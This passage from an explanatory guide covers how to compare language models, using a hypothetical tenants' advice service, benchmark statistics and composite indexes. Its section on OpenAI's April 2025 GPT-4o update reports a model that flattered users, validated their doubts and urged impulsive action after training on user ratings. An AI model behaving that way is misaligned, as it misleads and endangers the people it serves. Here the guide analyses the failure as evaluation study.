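| Runs | One, with the model's name visible | Five of each version for each model, with names hidden |
| Record | "A seemed better" | Every reply, with the date, exact model, system prompt and settings |

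Suppose A passes all five runs of the October version but only one of the August version, while B passes four October runs and all five August runs. A still looks slightly better on the October version alone, but it has mostly been answering that tenants can't leave yet, whatever their dates. Five runs on each version of one clause can't show that A does this with other leases, so the service should next write pairs for 20 more enquiries about leaving early.

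## Combining the methods and wording the result

After trying the paired lease prompts, the tenants' advice service suspects that A tells tenants they can't leave yet, whatever their dates. The prompts didn't show how often this happens or whether it should decide the choice between A and B. To find out, the service also needs the other methods, and the order in which it uses them matters.

### An order of work

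Exploratory prompts come first because they take little time and the service doesn't yet know what to measure. A colleague might spend a day trying real enquiries on both models and noting anything odd, such as a wrong date or a vague reply to an upset tenant, to build a list of things worth testing. The colleague can reword prompts and follow hunches, because none of these results will count as evidence about which model is better.

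The service then writes down its claims and the results that would count against them. It uses a static benchmark to test anything with a correct answer, such as an end date, and blind comparisons to test anything that depends on what tenants prefer. Running the benchmark first makes sense because the service can then drop a model that often gets dates wrong before hundreds of tenants read its answers.

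Finally, the service tries both models on fresh prompts, in the product that tenants will use. These prompts test what the first ones suggested.

The first prompts can't be used to test the pattern, because the evaluator noticed it in them. Suppose two models are equally good and the colleague tries five prompts on each of eight kinds of enquiry, picking a winner every time. For any one kind, the chance that the same model wins all five is 2/32, or 1 in 16. The chance of at least one such sweep among the eight kinds is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. After seeing B lose all five comparisons on deposits, the colleague may well conclude that it is bad at those questions. But if the models are equally good, the chance that B would also lose all five comparisons on new deposit questions is only 1 in 32.

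Even when a weakness is real, the prompts that first revealed it usually make it look worse than it is. The easiest protection is to divide the enquiries at random before anyone reads the answers, explore with one half and keep the other half for testing. Changing the names and dates in an exploratory prompt doesn't make it a new test, because the new version may share whatever peculiarity caused the failure. Only the claim that a model can fail in a certain way needs no second set, because a single verified failure establishes it.

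### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had results from all three methods when it released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, and it withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what each method found.

The fixed tests, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that they liked it. Internal experts also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily, and some testers were more concerned about a change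 in tone and style.

OpenAI had only these doubts as grounds for holding back the update, and it decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

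The fixed tests missed the problem because none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test had a less obvious weakness, which was that one of its measures was also used in training. The update's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating. A model trained to get good ratings will probably do well on a test that uses them, whether or not its answers have improved. The test also couldn't show much about longer-term effects. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days before the fuller report, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

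OpenAI also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including one to the model's use of memory. That is a good reason to run the last round of prompts on the finished product.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks, but that is easy to say in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If such doubts were common, blocking a release every time would be a poor rule. The doubts should at least have led to a test. Someone could have written 100 messages in which the user describes a reckless plan or a false belief, run the old and new versions on them, and asked people who didn't know which version was which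 to count the replies that went along with the plan or belief.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if A/B results were good and the evidence was only qualitative. Other changes included letting volunteers try updates early in some cases, and announcing even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

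### When the methods disagree

Before explaining a disagreement, an evaluator should check that there is one. If a benchmark score rises by 6 points and 200 votes split evenly, the votes have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the better model's true win rate could still be 57%. If the disagreement is larger than the margins of error, its direction suggests where to look:

| Result | Likely causes | Next check |
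|---|---|---|
| Benchmark up, votes flat | The gain is on harder questions than voters ask; voters can't see the improvement; test questions leaked into training | Compare votes on the hardest prompts; let voters choose again after seeing the correct answer; write new questions |
| Votes up, benchmark flat | Answers are longer, better formatted or more agreeable; explanations are clearer in ways the benchmark doesn't measure; the benchmark is saturated | Apply style control; ask readers to use the answer, for example to name the leaving date; run a harder test |
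| Both up, own prompts worse | Chance, if there are few prompts; the product uses a different system prompt; the model has a fault that neither test measures, such as flattery | Repeat with fresh prompts and hidden names; rerun the benchmark with the product's setup; write a test for the suspected fault |

The first row describes a common experience with strong models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Claude Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Artificial Analysis rates Fable 5.2 six points higher on its index. Both can be right if the index consists mostly of hard tasks and most people's questions are easy.

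A model's benchmark scores can also rise without the model meeting the standard a job requires. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*: benchmarks often measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. On real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, the best models in October scored 65% on average.

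### From three results to one decision

Suppose the advice service has finished its tests (all the numbers are invented). On the 500 benchmark questions, A leads by 2 ± 2.5 points, as in the earlier example. In blind comparisons, 1,000 tenants each vote once, without ties. A wins 54% of the votes (± 3.1 points), or 51% after style control. On 40 private prompts the service had kept back, A fails once and B fails six times.

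A hurried manager might write:

> Model A is better for our tenants. It scored higher on our benchmark, tenants preferred it, and it made a sixth as many mistakes on real enquiries.

Every number behind this summary is correct, but the earlier calculation showed that A's benchmark lead could be due to chance and is too small to matter to the service.

The votes show a preference for A, since the interval from 51% to 57% excludes an even split. With style control, the margin of error is at least as wide, so the interval runs from about 48% to 54% and includes an even split. Much of the preference may come from length and formatting. A's formatting could still be a reason to choose it if it helps tenants, but the service hasn't tested this.

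"A sixth as many mistakes" is based on seven failures. By Fisher's exact test, two equally reliable models would split seven failures at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. That test treats the results as separate samples, although both models answered the same prompts. An exact paired test gives 12.5% if the models failed on different prompts, and about 6% if A's one failure was on a prompt that B also failed. All three figures are above the usual 5% threshold.

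The prompts also test the suspicion about A. Say 12 of the 40 came from tenants who were free to leave on the date they wanted, and A's only failure was telling one of them to wait. That is far better than its record on the August version of the clause, but the 95% Wilson interval for one failure in 12 runs from about 1% to 35%, which is too wide to dismiss the problem.

Fisher's method, which is different from his exact test, is a formal way to combine the results behind the summary's claim that "all three methods agree". It adds up the logarithms of the p-values from independent tests. With the benchmark (p ≈ 0.15), the raw votes (p ≈ 0.011) and the private prompts (p ≈ 0.11), the combined p-value is below 0.01. Replacing the raw votes with the style-controlled votes (p ≈ 0.53) raises it to about 0.15. Even a low combined p-value would show only that the models differ in at least one respect,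 not which one. The manager's readers want to know whether A is more accurate, and tenants' preference for its answers can't establish that.

The data permit this summary:

> We compared the current versions of A and B using our own system prompt. A answered 84% of 500 tenancy questions correctly and B 82%. The 2-point difference (95% interval −0.5 to 4.5) could be due to chance, and it is smaller than the 5 points we had decided would matter. Of 1,000 tenants, 54% preferred A's answer (51% to 57%), but this falls to 51% when we adjust for length and formatting. On 40 other enquiries, A failed once and B six times, which is too few failures to show that A is more reliable. We haven't tested whether tenants who use either model write valid notices.

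If the models cost the same, the service should still choose A, because all the results lean towards A and nothing suggests that it would do harm. If A costs much more, these results don't justify the price.

The result from the private prompts is worth following up. If A really fails on 2.5% of enquiries and B on 15%, B would give 375 more bad answers over 3,000 enquiries a year. About 80 fresh prompts would have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that large. But the true difference is probably smaller, because the service singled this one out for looking large. If the rates are really 5% and 10%, the service would need about 430 prompts for the same chance.

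### How composite scores work

Someone with no time for any of this may look up a composite score, which combines many tests into one number. The simplest kind is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5 of the company's Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories:

| Category | Tests, with their weights and number of tasks |
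|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%, 91 tasks), AutomationBench-AA (5%, 657), GDP.pdf (5%, 100) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%, 132), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%, 66) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%, 70), CritPt v2 hard subset (10%, 40) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%, 3,000), HLE-Diamond (10%, 1,000) |

The weights make some tasks count far more than others. Each of the 40 physics problems in CritPt is worth 0.25 index points, as much as 75 factual questions in AA-Omniscience. Small tests with large weights also add noise. If a model can solve about half of all tasks like those in Terminal-Bench-Science, its index score could shift by up to about 1.8 points either way depending on which 70 tasks the test includes. The effect is smaller when comparing two models on the same tasks.

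The choice of tests also affects an average score. In early September 2026, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave that model an index score of 61. The next day, the company replaced GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions or answers "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late October, it introduced version 5, in which such tests make up 60% of the index. GPT-6 Astra then scored 57, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The open models hadn't got worse, but the new tests may be harder, or the open models may have been better prepared for the old ones. Readers can't tell which from the average alone.

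The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model instead of fixed weights. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines results from 41 benchmarks, and that a model can get a score without having taken all of them. The method is based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

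expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The model's capability, *C*, is its ECI. A program estimates all the values together, so a model gets a high ECI by doing well on benchmarks that other capable models do poorly on.

In an invented example, two models have capabilities of 160 and 165, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2. The models should score 50% and 73% on it, and 98% and 99% on an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and the same slope. Under the formula, a tiny lead on a saturated test can therefore be evidence of the same difference in ability as a large lead on a hard one. This makes the ECI useful for comparing models released years apart, which no single benchmark can do for long.

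The result depends on assumptions that an ordinary average doesn't need. The formula gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve, whether it tests chess puzzles or programming. It also treats missing results as uninformative, so a model could get too high a score if its developer skips the tests it does badly on. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test and says that scores are meaningful only when compared between models.

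Small differences on the ECI are uncertain too. In an Epoch AI dataset, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). The intervals extend much further above the scores than below them, perhaps because few benchmarks are hard enough to reveal the limits of the best models.

### One number or a profile

In November 2026, these indexes ranked the two strongest public models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* put Fable first on the Intelligence Index with 65 points. GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62, the score implied by the 5-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). According to Hong, the two models were roughly level at the top of the ECI. A third composite, in Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), put Astra first.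 It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, chosen because the strongest models should be especially valuable there. The fields include law but deliberately exclude government and real estate, so a tenants' advice service may learn little from the result.

Their predecessors' ranking had also depended on the index. In September, GPT-6 Astra was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index but 2 points ahead on the ECI, 166 to 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores for different fields. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering. Whether it came first overall therefore depended partly on how much programming the index included.

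The indexes differed less on Astra's weak point. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering, and Artificial Analysis found it no better than GPT-6 Astra in its separate index of coding agents. These findings could be more useful than any of the three rankings to someone choosing a programming assistant.

An average hides weaknesses that matter a great deal to some users. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. Avoiding such guesses makes up only 5% of the index score. If Astra never guessed and nothing else changed, its score would rise by only about 3 points, which a model can easily gain in other areas. For an advice service, a model that invents deadlines might be unusable however well it does at physics. The index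 also leaves out price and speed. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task on average.

There are still good reasons to average. Each test has its own faults and random errors, and combining many tests partly cancels these out. A company that publishes an index with fixed weights has less freedom to pick the results that suit it than a developer choosing which benchmarks to announce. Scores on different kinds of question also tend to rise together, as Paquin and Jain found for MMLU, so an average can give some evidence of how a model will do on tasks nobody has tested. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not apply directly to every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric.

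A profile reports each test separately. With a dozen scores, some differences between models will be due to chance, and readers can pick the ones that favor the model they already like.

The weights are hardest to defend when changing them would change the winner. Suppose model A scores 90% on dates and 60% on asking for missing information, while model B scores 80% and 74%. With equal weights, B leads by 77 to 75. If dates count for 70% of the total, A leads by 81 to about 78. Neither set of weights is more correct in general, but the service can choose its own by counting how many enquiries depend on each skill. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is easy compared with knowing which scores to raise.

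For most buyers, a composite score works best for making a shortlist. The final choice should rest on a profile of the few skills that matter, with a minimum score for any skill where failure would be serious. Some tests already have such a rule. AutomationBench-AA, for example, gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a safety rule, however much of the work it completes.

### What to report

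A reader can judge a result only if the evaluator reports how they produced it. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for programming benchmarks. Besides the audit results, leakage checks and second score mentioned earlier, the trail should include any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state, and how much uncertainty remains.

Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard when they publish results from their own private tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not say what the benchmark contained or how anyone had vetted it.

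This proposal is in tension with the move towards private questions. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them, and describing their faults in detail may reveal their content. An evaluator can reduce the problem by letting an independent reviewer see the questions and publishing the error rate the reviewer finds.

The report should disclose conflicts of interest even if nobody suspects bias. For example, Artificial Analysis announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on a new benchmark a week before it ranked OpenAI's model above Google's. The ranking didn't favour its partner, but readers should still know about the partnership.

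The advice service's report could fit on one page (the details are invented):

| Item | The service's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A gives the correct answer more often than B, by at least 5 points; tenants prefer A's answers. Both written down before testing |
| Model versions | The full names used in each provider's API, with the dates of testing |
| Setup | System prompt attached; default thinking level; no tools; one attempt per question |
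| Sample sizes | 500 questions from 500 leases; 1,000 votes from 1,000 tenants; 40 private prompts |
| Results and intervals | A leads by 2 points (−0.5 to 4.5); wins 54% of votes (51% to 57%), or 51% with style control (48% to 54%); 1 failure against 6 (p ≈ 0.11) |
| Answer key | Two advisers checked every answer before testing and removed 12 ambiguous questions |
| Leakage checks | Questions come from private enquiries; a web search found no copies; neither provider may train on them |
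| Variants tried | Four system prompts, compared on 100 separate questions; the best one used for both models |
| Conflicts of interest | A's provider gave the service $2,000 of free use |
| Untested uses | Conversations of several messages; enquiries in other languages; whether tenants write valid notices |
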